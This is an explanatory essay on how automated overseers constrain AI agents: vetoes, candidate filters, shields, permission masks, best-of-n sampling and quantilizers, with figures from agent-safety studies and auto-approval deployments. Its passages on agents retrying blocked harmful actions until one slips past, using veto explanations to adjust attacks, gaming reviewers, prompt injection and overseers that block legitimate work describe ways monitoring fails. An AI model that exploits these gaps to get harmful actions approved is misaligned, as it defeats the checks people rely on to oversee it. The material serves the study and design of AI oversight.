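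When one action in 1,000 is harmful, reducing false rejections raises the share of rejections that are correct far more than catching the last few harmful actions does. An overseer that caught every harmful action but rejected 2 percent of good ones would be right in less than 5 percent of its rejections. One that caught 90 percent of harmful actions and rejected 0.2 percent of good ones would be right in 31 percent. This is a good reason for Anthropic's second stage. About 1 percent of the first stage's objections would be correct, compared with about 17 percent of those the second stage upholds.

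The test by Ji and colleagues shows the same effect in reverse. The classifier made many more errors of both kinds than on everyday traffic, yet 27 of its 49 rejections were correct, because more than half of the actions in the test were unsafe. A developer who measures an overseer on a test full of attacks will therefore greatly overestimate how often its rejections are correct in ordinary use.

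A veto can be worthwhile even if most rejections are wrong. In the 4 percent example, the overseer wrongly rejects about 22 actions for every harmful one it stops. Those false rejections are well worth accepting if each one only makes the agent retry once and the harmful action would have deleted a production database. But if every rejection goes to a person, that person will see about 22 false alarms for each real one and may stop taking the alarms seriously.

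### Stopping, retrying and explaining

Several experiments measure both the harm an agent does and the work it completes when an overseer can reject its actions. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) tested five small and medium-sized Qwen models on customer service tasks for a shop, an airline and a telecom company. They wrote the company rules in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and used a program to check every tool call against them. In one version of the veto, the agent learned only that its call had not gone through. In the other, it also learned which rule it had broken and received a hint, such as to ask the customer to confirm an exchange.

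| | No veto | Veto without explanation | Veto with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Runs in which an AI judge found a broken rule | 9.7% | 5.6% | 6.5% |

Agents carried out at least 33 calls that the Lean rules forbid without the veto, and none with it. The judge still found broken rules because the program covered only the part of company policy that it could check.

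Adding explanations to the veto restored about half of the completed tasks that the plain veto had lost. Agents repeated blocked calls less often, and the number of blocked actions they recovered from rose from 34 to 48. But the largest model completed fewer tasks with explanations (71.2 percent) than with the plain veto (75.9 percent). Sankar and colleagues ran each task only once per version, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

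*MENTOR* (2026) gives examples of how a plain veto can waste effort. One agent had to book an economy flight because its user had no urgent business reason for a better seat. In 13 of 20 runs, the overseer blocked its attempt to book business class without telling it what to do instead, and in 5 runs the agent never booked a flight. In another case, an overseer blocked 50 calls in a row, insisting that the agent ask the user for confirmation before doing anything. Real overseers tend to reject a retry for the same reason they rejected the last attempt, which makes repeated false rejections more likely than if each were independent. With an independent 2 percent chance of false rejection on each try, three in a row would happen about eight times in a million.

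Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026) argue in *ToolSafe* against ending the task at the first alarm, because an attacker's instructions are often mixed in with legitimate work. Their overseer gives the agent feedback and lets it continue. Compared with agents that had no overseer, this cut harmful tool calls by 65 percent on average and raised the completion of legitimate tasks under prompt injection by about 10 percent. A veto can raise completion here because the attack would otherwise divert the agent from the user's task.

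Developers handle the retry differently. *Environment Steering* (2026) keeps the agent's earlier progress, so the agent revises only the rejected action. In *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026), the agent uses the feedback to decide whether to refuse the task or change its plan, and the overseer checks any new plan. *OSGuard* allows a fixed number of retries and then counts the task as a failure.

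Limits on retries also make it less likely that a harmful action gets through, because each new attempt gives the overseer another chance to miss one. If an overseer misses 17 percent of harmful actions and its errors are independent, an agent that tries three variations of a harmful action has a 43 percent chance of getting at least one through. Explaining vetoes could make this worse by showing the agent what to change. The overseer in *StepGuard* does not give the agent its reasons, and Trębacz and colleagues watch for attempts to game the reviewer.

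### Better evidence for the overseer

Being stricter does not help an overseer that lacks the information to tell good actions from bad ones. A command to build a project may be harmless in one folder and delete the source code in another, depending on the script it runs. For *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) made 102 pairs of tasks with the same request and command but different code behind the command. An overseer that read the whole conversation rejected 61.8 percent of the harmless versions and still let harm happen in 17.6 percent of the dangerous ones.

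The paper's system, Caper, first runs each command in a sealed copy of the workspace and gives the overseer a short report of what happened. If the overseer rejects the command, Caper restores the earlier state. With this report, the same overseer rejected only 1 percent of the harmless versions, and harm fell to 7.8 percent. Asking the model to predict the command's effects reduced harm further, to 3.9 percent. However, it left false rejections at 61.8 percent, because the overseer identified the right risks but could not rule them out.

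On a broader set of 682 tasks, Caper reduced harmful outcomes from 19.7 percent without a veto to 6.7 percent, but safely completed tasks also fell, from 57.4 to 48.6 percent. Part of the difference comes from tasks that the agent declined or paused before doing harm. In the same setup, three models built to flag unsafe content or actions, including the overseer that Mou and colleagues trained for tool calls, reduced harm only to between 16.0 and 18.8 percent, and safe completions fell to between 44.7 and 53.1 percent. Although Caper runs the command first in a sealed copy, it cannot undo effects that leave that copy, such as a message to an outside server, and its report may miss harm that only appears later.

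Blanket restrictions can reduce task completion much more. In *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested six coding agents with their built-in protections on and off. Cutting off network access reduced the attack success rate from 57.1 to 0.8 percent, but also reduced task completion by 24.5 percentage points. Blocking a list of dangerous commands reduced attacks and slightly improved completion. Skipping approval prompts let agents finish more tasks, but raised the attack success rate from 29.2 to 95.6 percent.

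### People who approve by habit

Auto mode and Auto-review replace a person who would otherwise click "approve" many times a day. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. This does not prove they are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 percent of actions if one in 1,000 were harmful.

Better evidence comes from an experiment that Anthropic commissioned with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the software replaced one permission prompt with a prompt for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers rejected it, while auto mode rejected 89 percent of the same commands. Testers rejected about 17 percent of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5 percent of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Requiring approval from both the tester and auto mode would have stopped only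 six more commands than auto mode alone.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer whose files are at risk. Anthropic also has an interest in the result. But low stakes alone don't easily explain the decline over a session, since the stakes did not change. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so other differences between the two groups may explain part of this gap.

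People who carefully review an agent's output may not review its actions as carefully. CodeReport Global's *AI Coding Agent Permissions* (2026) describes a survey of 203 users of coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61 percent said they often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely. People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans the agent submits for approval, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests.

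Frequent prompts can also lead people to turn off the protection. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks, and nearly half of users of the command-line version had written rules that automatically allow some shell commands. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### Time and computing cost

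Checks slow an agent down because it usually has to wait for the verdict. In tests by Wu and colleagues, Caper's overseer took a median of 3.2 seconds per command, and the sealed copy added about half a second when the overseer approved, for a total of about three minutes over 50 commands. The model calls cost about 1.9 cents per task, compared with 1.7 cents when the overseer received no report of the command's effects, so most of the expense comes from having an overseer.

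To lower the cost, Anthropic's classifier reasons at length only about actions that its quick first stage flags. The second stage gets almost the same input as the first, so it can reuse most of the first stage's processing. In August 2026, Anthropic stopped charging Claude Code subscribers on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans for the classifier's extra computing.

Waiting for a person usually slows work more than automated review does. In the Codex illustration, manual approval would interrupt the user 720 times in 10,000 actions, while Auto-review would interrupt them 3 times. Anthropic reports that business users of auto mode submit about 25 percent more code changes, although the teams that adopted it may have been more productive anyway.

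OpenAI advises users who see too many routine reviews to widen the sandbox slightly, for example by adding a scratch folder or allowing one specific test command. Broad exceptions, such as allowing every Python command, would remove much of the protection.

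## Filtering the candidates before the policy chooses

A candidate filter removes the actions the overseer rejects and leaves the final choice to the policy. The result therefore depends heavily on the policy's second and third choices, which a veto with a fixed fallback never uses.

For a policy that samples its actions, removing a candidate means setting its probability to zero and scaling up the others until they add up to 1 again. Engineers call this a *mask*. With p(a) again standing for the policy's probability of action a, the formula that Krasowski and colleagues give amounts to:

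new probability of a = p(a) / p if the overseer accepts a, and 0 otherwise

Here p without brackets is the acceptance rate, the total probability the policy gives to actions the overseer accepts. If the policy always takes its top action, it will now take the most probable action the overseer accepts.

### Second choices in the build example

With a threshold of 0.5, the overseer in the build example rejects only the deletion of the failing test (A). The first policy then chooses the correct repair (B), worth 10. The second policy chooses the setting that silences the check (F), worth −6. Deleting the test is worth −5, so the second policy does more damage with the filter than with no overseer, even though the overseer was right to reject A. A plain veto would have led both policies to ask the user, which is worth 1.

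The table shows how the results change with the threshold. The last two columns are averages for policies that sample.

| Threshold | Candidates left | First policy's top choice | Second policy's top choice | First policy, sampling | Second policy, sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | All six | A: −5 | A: −5 | 0.15 | −2.25 |
| 0.50 | B, C, D, E, F | B: 10 | F: −6 | 3.58 | −0.42 |
| 0.58 | B, C, D, E | B: 10 | C: 4 | 5.50 | 3.57 |
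| 0.65 | C, D, E | C: 4 | C: 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.85 | D | D: −8 | D: −8 | −8 | −8 |

At 0.65, both policies choose the narrow workaround (C), because the filter has removed B and F, the only actions they rated differently. The first policy's result is 6 lower than at a threshold of 0.5, and the second's is 10 higher. At 0.85, both policies have to choose the convincing repair that leaves the fault (D), because it is the only action left. The stricter the threshold, the more the overseer's ranking decides the outcome, until the filter does the same thing as overseer re-ranking.

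For policies that sample, a filter is better than a veto exactly when m, the average true value of the accepted actions weighted by the policy's probabilities, is greater than f, the value of the fallback. The filter yields m on average. The veto yields p·m + (1 − p)·f, where p is the probability that the policy samples an accepted action, because the fallback replaces every rejected action. At a threshold of 0.5, m is 3.58 for the first policy and −0.42 for the second, and the fallback, asking the user, is worth 1. The filter is therefore better for the first policy, and the veto is better for the second, where it averages 0.15. If the fallback instead left the build broken on release day, at a value of −7, the filter would be better for both.

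### Shields

Much of the work on filters comes from reinforcement learning, where researchers want an agent to stay safe while it explores. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) proposed a *shield*, a program that keeps a learning agent within a set of formal safety rules. Engineers can put the shield before the agent, where it lists the safe actions at every step and the agent picks one, or after the agent, where it checks each action the agent proposes and replaces only the unsafe ones.

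The ranked list belongs to the second arrangement. The shield picks a safe action from outside the list only if every action on it is unsafe. If the list ranks every available action, the result is the same as filtering first and letting the agent take its highest-ranked remaining action. If the list has one entry, the shield acts as a veto. In the build example, lengthening the list from one action to two improves the first policy's result from 1 to 10 and worsens the second policy's from 1 to −6.

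One practical advantage of placing the shield after the agent is that it works with a finished policy that was not designed to work with one. A shield placed before the agent needs an agent that can accept a restricted list of actions.

To build a shield, engineers write the safety rules in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must hold at every moment or at the next one. They also supply a rough model of how the environment can behave. An algorithm then treats safety as a game in which the environment may make any move the model allows. It finds all the states from which the controller can follow the rules forever, and the shield permits only actions that are certain to lead to one of those states.

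Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate this with a hot water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the inlet valve must stay in each new position for at least three seconds. An open valve can let in 2 litres a second, and there may be no outflow, so opening it can add 6 litres before the controller is allowed to close it. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. An overseer that checked only the current level would allow the valve to open at 95.

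Alshiekh and colleagues proved that the shield always leaves at least one action available and never lets the agent break the rules. They also proved that the shield blocks an action only if the action could lead to a violation in some environment consistent with the model. Like other safety proofs of this kind, these hold only if the model is complete.

Engineers often don't know all the dangerous actions in advance. In *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022) built a shield from experience. Whenever an agent makes a catastrophic mistake, the system records the situation and the action in a table, and no agent that shares the table can repeat it. If the records are correct, this shield never blocks a safe action, but it can't block a mistake that no agent has made yet. A learned classifier could recognize similar mistakes before they happen, but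 it would also reject some safe actions and allow some repeated mistakes. Shperberg and colleagues also point out that an inaccurate shield can discard the best action available.

A rule that doesn't depend on how the system reached its current state can also discard good actions. *Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation* (Chen, 2023) gives the example of a wheeled robot that tends to malfunction after two right turns in a row. A fixed mask would have to permanently block right turns at certain places, which could rule out the best route. A mask that depends on the robot's last action blocks a right turn only when the robot has just made one. Such a mask can still discard good actions. For example, if the robot may turn right only after two moves up, it can never turn right in the bottom two rows of a four-by-four grid.

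### Filtering and repeated vetoes

A system can get the same result as a filter without judging every candidate. Suppose it draws an action from the policy, asks the overseer, and draws again after each rejection. The chance that it accepts action a on the first draw is p(a). The chance that it rejects the first draw and accepts a on the second is (1 − p)·p(a), and so on. The total is:

p(a) × (1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + …) = p(a) / p

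This is exactly the filtered probability. Statisticians call the procedure *rejection sampling*, and *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) uses it to draw only text that satisfies a given constraint. As *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out, many papers use "rejection sampling" to mean best-of-n sampling, which is a different procedure.

The overseer judges 1/p draws on average. In the build example that is about 1.7, compared with six for a filter that checks the whole list.

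The two procedures are equivalent only if each draw is independent of the earlier ones and the overseer always gives the same verdict on the same action. Deployed agents usually break the first condition. Claude Code and Codex, for example, explain each rejection, so the agent's next proposal depends on that explanation. A policy that always takes its top action also breaks the first condition, because it will keep proposing the rejected action unless the system removes it from the list.

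Inconsistent verdicts break the second condition. A filter judges each action once, but with repeated vetoes the agent can propose a bad action several times, and a single approval lets it through. Storing the verdict on each action prevents this if the system can recognize the same action when the agent words it differently. An overseer that grows more suspicious after each rejection may instead reject actions that a filter would have passed.

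### How much pressure a filter applies

When a policy samples, filtering makes every accepted action 1/p times as likely as before. Because this ratio is the same for all of them, the KL divergence is its logarithm, ln(1/p). In the build example with a threshold of 0.5, p is 0.6, so each accepted action becomes about 1.67 times as likely and the KL divergence is 0.51 nats. The faulty repair (D) rises from 5 to 8.3 percent, with no extra increase for having the overseer's highest score.

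*Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* explains that filtering stays as close to the original policy as any method that avoids the rejected actions can. In the same example, the veto moved 0.99 nats away from that policy.

The 1/p ratio also limits how much an overseer's mistakes can matter. Suppose the policy takes some harmful action once in 10,000 decisions, and the overseer wrongly accepts it. If the overseer accepts half of what the policy proposes, the harmful action occurs once in 5,000 decisions. If it accepts only 1 percent, the action occurs once in 100. A very strict overseer can therefore make a rare harmful action common by wrongly accepting it. In best-of-n sampling, the limit is n instead of 1/p.

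This limit doesn't apply to a policy that always takes its top action. Without an overseer, the second policy always deletes the test, so it never silences the check. With the filter, it silences the check every time. The policy gives all of its probability to one action, so if the overseer rejects that action, p is zero and 1/p is infinite. A language model that samples with very little randomness comes close to this case.

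When a policy takes the highest-ranked action that passes the filter, a single false acceptance can be enough to cause harm, and a longer list of candidates makes one more likely. Suppose a policy ranks 100 harmful actions above every harmless one, and the overseer independently rejects each harmful action 95 percent of the time. The chance that at least one gets through is 99.4 percent, and the policy then takes the highest-ranked of those that do. Now suppose another policy samples from the accepted actions in proportion to its original probabilities, half of which were spread evenly over the same 100 harmful actions. If the same overseer accepts all the harmless actions, this policy carries out a harmful one only about 5 percent of the time.

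### Replacement, projection and masking compared

Masking looks like the cleanest method in safe reinforcement learning because it preserves the policy's preferences among the safe actions. Krasowski and colleagues compared it with action replacement, which is a veto, and with *action projection*, which changes an unsafe action to the closest safe one. If a steering controller outputs an unsafe 30-degree turn, projection might change it to the largest safe turn, say 20 degrees. Projection requires a meaningful distance between actions, and there is no such distance between shell commands in a list.

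The two tasks were balancing an inverted pendulum and stabilizing a simulated quadrotor that moves in two dimensions. Krasowski and colleagues ran five learning algorithms with ten random seeds each, and kept the safety method active during and after training. The replacement method swapped unsafe actions for random safe ones. All three methods kept the system safe throughout. Results differed little on the pendulum task. The next table gives average rewards on the quadrotor task for four of the algorithms, where values closer to zero are better. "Continuous" algorithms can choose any value in a range, and "discrete" ones choose from a fixed list.

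| Learning algorithm | Replacement | Projection | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO (continuous) | −0.39 | −0.31 | −0.43 |
| PPO (discrete) | −0.13 | −0.34 | −0.25 |
| TD3 (continuous) | −0.19 | −0.25 | −0.16 |
| DQN (discrete) | −0.05 | −0.09 | −0.15 |

Replacement also did better than projection with the fifth algorithm, SAC (−0.15 compared with −0.20). Across all five algorithms, replacement changed 0 to 23 percent of the policy's actions, and projection changed 12 to 52 percent. Masking has no such figure because the policy never proposes an unsafe action. Without any safety method, the three continuous algorithms had violation rates of 94 to 96 percent and rewards below −0.85. Discrete PPO learned to stay safe by itself and reached a reward of −0.11, slightly better than it did with any of the three methods in the table.

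One reason masking did worse is that the continuous version shrank the whole range of actions to fit inside the safe range. This changed safe proposals as well as unsafe ones, so it was not a true filter. It also required the safe range to be a box with the same centre as the full range, which left out many safe actions. Krasowski and colleagues consider this unsuitable for many problems.

This does not explain the results for the discrete algorithms, where replacement still did better even though masking did set unsafe actions to zero. Random replacements may have helped these policies learn by making them try a wider range of safe actions. The gap may also be partly noise, because the masking results varied widely (standard deviations of 0.14 and 0.16). There is a more specific explanation for projection. The closest safe action usually lies at the edge of the safe range, and after a few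 such actions the system has few safe options left.

The benchmark shows that masking continuous actions takes careful design, but it is weak evidence against filtering a list of commands. Krasowski and colleagues found masking easy to implement for discrete actions and judged that it performs well there.

In *Excluding the Irrelevant* (2024), Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues later developed three masks for more complicated safe ranges. The ray mask moves each action along a straight line toward the centre of the safe range. The generator mask has the policy choose a point in a simple cube of settings, and a formula then maps that point to a safe action. Only the distributional mask works like the filter described above, by cutting off the unsafe part of the probability distribution and scaling up the rest. The 1/p limit applies only to this mask, because the other two move probability from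 unsafe actions to particular safe ones.

On four control tasks, the algorithm learned faster and reached higher final rewards with each of the three masks than without one. The distributional mask requires more computing because the cut-off distribution can't be sampled directly. Stolz and colleagues instead draw each action with a random walk of N³ steps, where N is the number of quantities the controller sets.

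### Permission masks for tools

For an AI agent that uses tools, the most reliable filter is often a list of permissions, which a simple program can check without judging whether an action is wise. *Counterfactual Tool Ranking under Utility, Cost, and Privilege Constraints* (Li, 2026) describes a test with eleven tools for typical office work, such as reading documents, closing support tickets and giving customers discounts. At each decision, the system removes every tool call the user is not authorized to make but always keeps the option of doing nothing. The policy then ranks the remaining options.

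The filter checks the whole call, including the records it affects and any amounts, because permission to use a tool rarely covers every record. Someone may have the right to read one file and edit another, and a system that stored one list of their rights and another of their files would let them edit both. The filter automatically rejects calls to unknown tools.

Permissions can change between ranking and execution. In one of Li's test conditions, an administrator withdraws permission after ranking in 12 percent of tasks. The system therefore checks the chosen call again just before carrying it out, which adds a veto to the filter. None of the policies carried out an unauthorized call. Li notes that this result is expected from a fixed rule that covers every route to the data, and that it doesn't show whether the policies understood the permissions.

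An authorized action can still be a bad one. An employee may have the right to close a ticket but need a manager's approval first, and the agent's information about approvals is sometimes out of date. Li tried to reduce such mistakes with an additional filter that removed any call with fewer than five similar cases in the training data. The system acted only if the predicted value, minus a penalty for uncertainty, was high enough.

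| Selection method | Tasks in which it acted | Tasks completed | Unsafe outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned ranking | 73.1% | 57.8% | 0.50% |
| Learned ranking with evidence filter | 43.9% | 37.8% | 0.62% |
| Always the tool with the fullest checks | 81.3% | 55.9% | 0% |

The evidence filter reduced the number of completed tasks by about a third. Unsafe outcomes became slightly more common, and their share of the actions carried out doubled from about 0.7 to 1.4 percent. The filter removed calls that were rare in the training data, but rarity had little to do with whether an approval was out of date. Using the tool that does its own approval check prevented every unsafe outcome, although it cost about twice as much per completed task as the learned ranking.

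### Empty and nearly empty candidate sets

If the overseer rejects every candidate, the filter's formula divides by zero, and the system needs another rule. Shperberg and colleagues' method switches to a separate default policy. Li's system always has at least one candidate left because doing nothing is exempt from the filter. Alshiekh and colleagues' shield avoids the problem by looking ahead.

Systems that draw a limited number of outputs can also end up with nothing acceptable. If the overseer accepts 5 percent of what the policy produces, the chance that it rejects all 20 outputs in a batch of 20 is 36 percent. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) analyses a rejection-sampling algorithm that returns the first output when every draw is rejected. This is reasonable when the aim is to improve average answer quality. In a safety filter it would be a serious mistake, because the system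 would carry out an action that the overseer had just rejected.

A filter that leaves very few actions can give a worse result than one that leaves none. In the build example, a threshold above 0.95 rejects everything, so a system that then asks the user gets a value of 1. A threshold of 0.85 leaves only the faulty repair, which the system carries out every time, for a value of −8. Exempting "ask the user" from the filter helps only partly, because a policy that samples would then choose between asking and the faulty repair with equal probability, for an average of −3.5.

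A developer can prevent this by using the fallback whenever the acceptance rate p is below some minimum. If the policy samples its actions, a minimum of 0.2 means that filtering can't make any action more than five times as likely. At a threshold of 0.85, p is 0.05, so the system would fall back to asking the user.

Keeping a safe option on the list is also of little use if the policy never chooses it. Li gave two very small language models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, 128 questions that none of the available functions suited. Both models could decline to call a function, but neither did so for any of the questions.

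### The cost of judging every candidate

A filter over a fixed list requires one judgment per action, while a veto with a prepared fallback requires only one judgment, however long the list is. When there are few enough situations and actions, engineers can work out the safe actions for each situation in advance, as Alshiekh and colleagues do, so the filter only has to look them up.

When the overseer is itself a language model, the time and money spent on each judgment matter more. Caper's overseer needed 3.2 seconds per command. At that speed, judging six candidates one after another would take about 19 seconds per decision, or 16 minutes over a task with 50 decisions. Judging them in parallel would shorten the wait, but the developer would still pay for six judgments.

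An overseer cannot check every reply or code change that a language model might write, so in practice it judges a few that the policy has sampled. The number of samples needed to get one acceptable output can rise quickly with the number of requirements. If a code change has to pass 20 independent checks and each sample has an 80 percent chance of passing each check, only about 1.2 percent of samples pass them all, and the system would need about 87 samples on average to find one that does.

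If the policy always takes its top action, the overseer can avoid much of this work by going down the policy's ranking and stopping at the first action it accepts. The result is the same as with a full filter. In the build example, the overseer judges two actions instead of six for either policy. It rejects deleting the test, then accepts the correct repair from the first policy and the silenced check from the second.

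## The overseer picks the winner: how best-of-n works

Overseer re-ranking gives the final choice to the overseer, whereas a candidate filter leaves it to the policy. The most common version of re-ranking is best-of-n sampling, in which the system draws n independent outputs from the policy and returns the one the overseer scores highest.

Developers can add best-of-n to a finished policy, because it needs only the policy's outputs. It works for any purpose the overseer can score. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) mention in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that Meta trained its Llama 2 language models on best-of-n outputs, and that other researchers have used the method for jailbreaking (getting a model to break its safety rules).

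### What is left of the policy's ranking

Suppose all six actions in the build example are candidates. The overseer gives its highest score, 0.95, to the convincing repair that leaves the fault (D), so with either policy the system carries out D, for a true value of −8. With the same candidates and overseer scores, a filter with a threshold of 0.5 led the first policy to the correct repair (B), worth 10. The two methods differ only in who makes the final choice.

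When the system draws its candidates from the policy, the policy's probabilities still affect which ones appear. An output with probability p appears at least once in n draws with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If the policy writes a correct repair 1 percent of the time, the system needs about 69 draws for a 50 percent chance of getting one, and about 300 for a 95 percent chance. A policy that always takes its top action produces the same candidate n times, so best-of-n has no effect.

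Beirami and colleagues give the exact probability of each result. Let F be the chance that a single draw scores no higher than action a, and G the chance that it scores strictly lower. If no two actions have the same score, best-of-n picks a with probability Fⁿ − Gⁿ, because every draw must score no higher than a, and at least one must be a itself. In the build example this gives:

| n | First policy's average value | Second policy's average value | Chance of B, first policy | Chance of D, either policy |
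|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | −2.25 | 25% | 5% |
| 2 | 2.09 | −0.67 | 31% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.50 | 0.10 | 30% | 14% |
| 4 | 2.22 | 0.37 | 25% | 19% |
| 8 | −0.20 | −0.65 | 10% | 34% |
| 16 | −3.42 | −3.44 | 1% | 56% |
| 64 | −7.66 | −7.66 | 0% | 96% |

A few draws help, mainly because the system stops deleting the test. As n grows further, D appears in more batches and wins whenever it does. The first policy is much better than the second at n = 1, but the difference has almost vanished by n = 16. The policies differ only in how often they propose B and F, and a batch of 16 nearly always contains a candidate that the overseer scores higher than B or F.

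### How far best-of-n moves the policy

The KL divergence of best-of-n has a simple formula. Each output has a rank u, the fraction of the policy's draws that the overseer scores lower. If no single output has a noticeable probability, the rank of one draw is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n draws ranks below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ. The density of its rank is therefore n·uⁿ⁻¹, compared with 1 for a single draw.

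KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio under the new distribution:

KL = average of ln(n·uⁿ⁻¹) = ln n + (n − 1) × (average of ln u)

For the best of n draws, uⁿ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the logarithm of such a number averages −1. The average of ln u is therefore −1/n, and:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

| n | KL divergence (nats) | Chance of beating one ordinary draw on the overseer's score |
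|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98.5% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 99.9% |

The last column is n/(n + 1). If you add an ordinary draw to the n candidates, each of the n + 1 outputs is equally likely to score highest, so the ordinary draw scores highest one time in n + 1. Going from 16 candidates to 64 quadruples the compute and raises this figure by less than five percentage points.

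Many papers had treated the KL formula as exact, but Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound when outputs can repeat. Their simplest case is a policy with two equally likely outputs. Even if the system always returns the better one, its KL divergence from the policy is only ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. They also showed that the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the policy's most likely output. The formula is therefore very accurate for long replies, which almost never repeat word for word, but can be poor for an agent choosing among a few commands.

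In the build example, the true figure for the first policy is 1.76 nats at n = 16, close to the formula's 1.84. At n = 64, the true figure is 2.83 nats, while the formula gives 3.17, which is more than the 3.00 nats needed to carry out D every time.

A small KL divergence limits how much the average true value can change. In *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) use a standard inequality to show that the average can rise by at most √(KL/2) times the range of possible values. The same limit applies to a fall. For n = 4 the limit is 56 percent of the range, and for n = 64 it is more than the whole range, so it rules nothing out.

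### Why nothing becomes more than n times likelier

A more useful limit applies to rare outputs. Best-of-n can return an output from a given set only if at least one of the n draws is in that set. If a single draw is in the set with probability p, the probability that at least one of n draws is in it is at most n·p. Best-of-n can therefore make any output or kind of output at most n times as likely as it is in a single draw, however much the overseer overrates it.

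If a policy writes a harmful command once in 10,000 outputs, best-of-16 will carry one out at most 16 times in 10,000. Over a task of 50 decisions, the chance of at least one harmful command rises from 0.5 percent to at most 7.7 percent. This limit does not apply when the system scores every action on a fixed list, as in the version of the build example with all six candidates. An action that the policy would almost never take can then win every time.

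The limit also gives little protection when bad actions are common. In the build example, 5 percent of the first policy's proposals are D, so with an n of 20 or more, the limit would allow the system to choose D at every decision.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a design with the same kind of limit as a safer alternative to always taking the highest-scoring action. A *quantilizer* starts with a trusted distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, weighted by how likely each one is, and picks at random from the top fraction q by score. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the trusted distribution. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, picking from the top 10 percent therefore leads to at most 10 times the expected harm of the trusted distribution, and picking from the top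 1 percent to at most 100 times.

Best-of-16 and a quantilizer with q = 1/16 can each raise an action's probability at most 16-fold. The quantilizer always picks from the top sixteenth, whereas best-of-16 has no candidate from the top sixteenth in 36 percent of batches. When best-of-16 has several such candidates, it picks the highest.

| Method | Largest possible increase in an output's probability | KL divergence (nats) | Average percentile of the score |
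|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 | 16 times | 1.84 | 94.1 |
| Quantilizer, top 1/16 | 16 times | 2.77 | 96.9 |
| Quantilizer, top 16 percent | 6.3 times | 1.84 | 92.0 |

The quantilizer scores higher than best-of-n when both are held to the same limit on rare disasters, which agrees with Taylor's proof that the quantilizer is optimal among strategies with such a limit. Best-of-n scores higher when the two have the same KL divergence instead. The first comparison should matter more to developers who worry most about rare, very harmful outputs.

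*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) describes an easy way to build what is in effect a quantilizer. The system draws N outputs and returns one at random from the best N/M. With 160 draws and M = 16, it picks from the top 10. In ordinary best-of-n, n sets both the amount of computing and the optimization pressure. In this version M alone sets the pressure, so extra draws make the system more precise without pushing it further toward outputs the overseer overrates.

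To work out how small q should be, the essay *When to use quantilization* treats true value as the score plus a part that the score misses. If the missed part is never positive, and on the trusted distribution it lowers true value by at most k on average, then a quantilizer's average true value is at least its average score minus k/q. No other strategy has a better guarantee. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and k is 0.001, copying the trusted distribution guarantees about 0.50, picking from the top 4.5 percent guarantees 0.96, and picking from the top 0.1 percent guarantees nothing.

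Under these assumptions, always taking the highest-scoring action has no guarantee, since all the hidden harm could lie in that one action. Taking that action may be best, however, if the hidden part has a known worst case. If the hidden part can be extremely good as well as extremely bad, only copying the trusted distribution is safe, because large hidden gains on some actions could mask equally large losses among the highest-scoring ones.

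A quantilizer is only as safe as its trusted distribution, so a language model that often cheats on tests is a poor choice for that distribution. According to MIRI's summary, quantilizers also behave poorly in repeated games, and when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Repetition is a serious problem for agents because the limit applies to each decision separately. If each of ten steps can become four times as likely, a particular ten-step plan can become 4¹⁰, or about a million, times as likely.

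The limit also reduces capability. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* points out that a model imitating ordinary people is very unlikely to take over the world, but also very unlikely to solve problems in quantum chemistry, because ordinary people rarely do either. Prompting it to act as an unusually capable person makes both good results and some bad ones more likely.

### The winner's curse

An overseer can be right on average about every candidate and still overrate the one it picks. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the *winner's curse* in auctions, where the bidder who most overestimates an item's worth tends to win it and overpay.

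Suppose every candidate has a true value of 5, and the overseer's score is either 2 too high or 2 too low, with equal probability. A single candidate scores 5 on average. With four candidates, the highest score is 7 unless all four errors are negative, so the winner's score averages 6.75 even though its true value is still 5.

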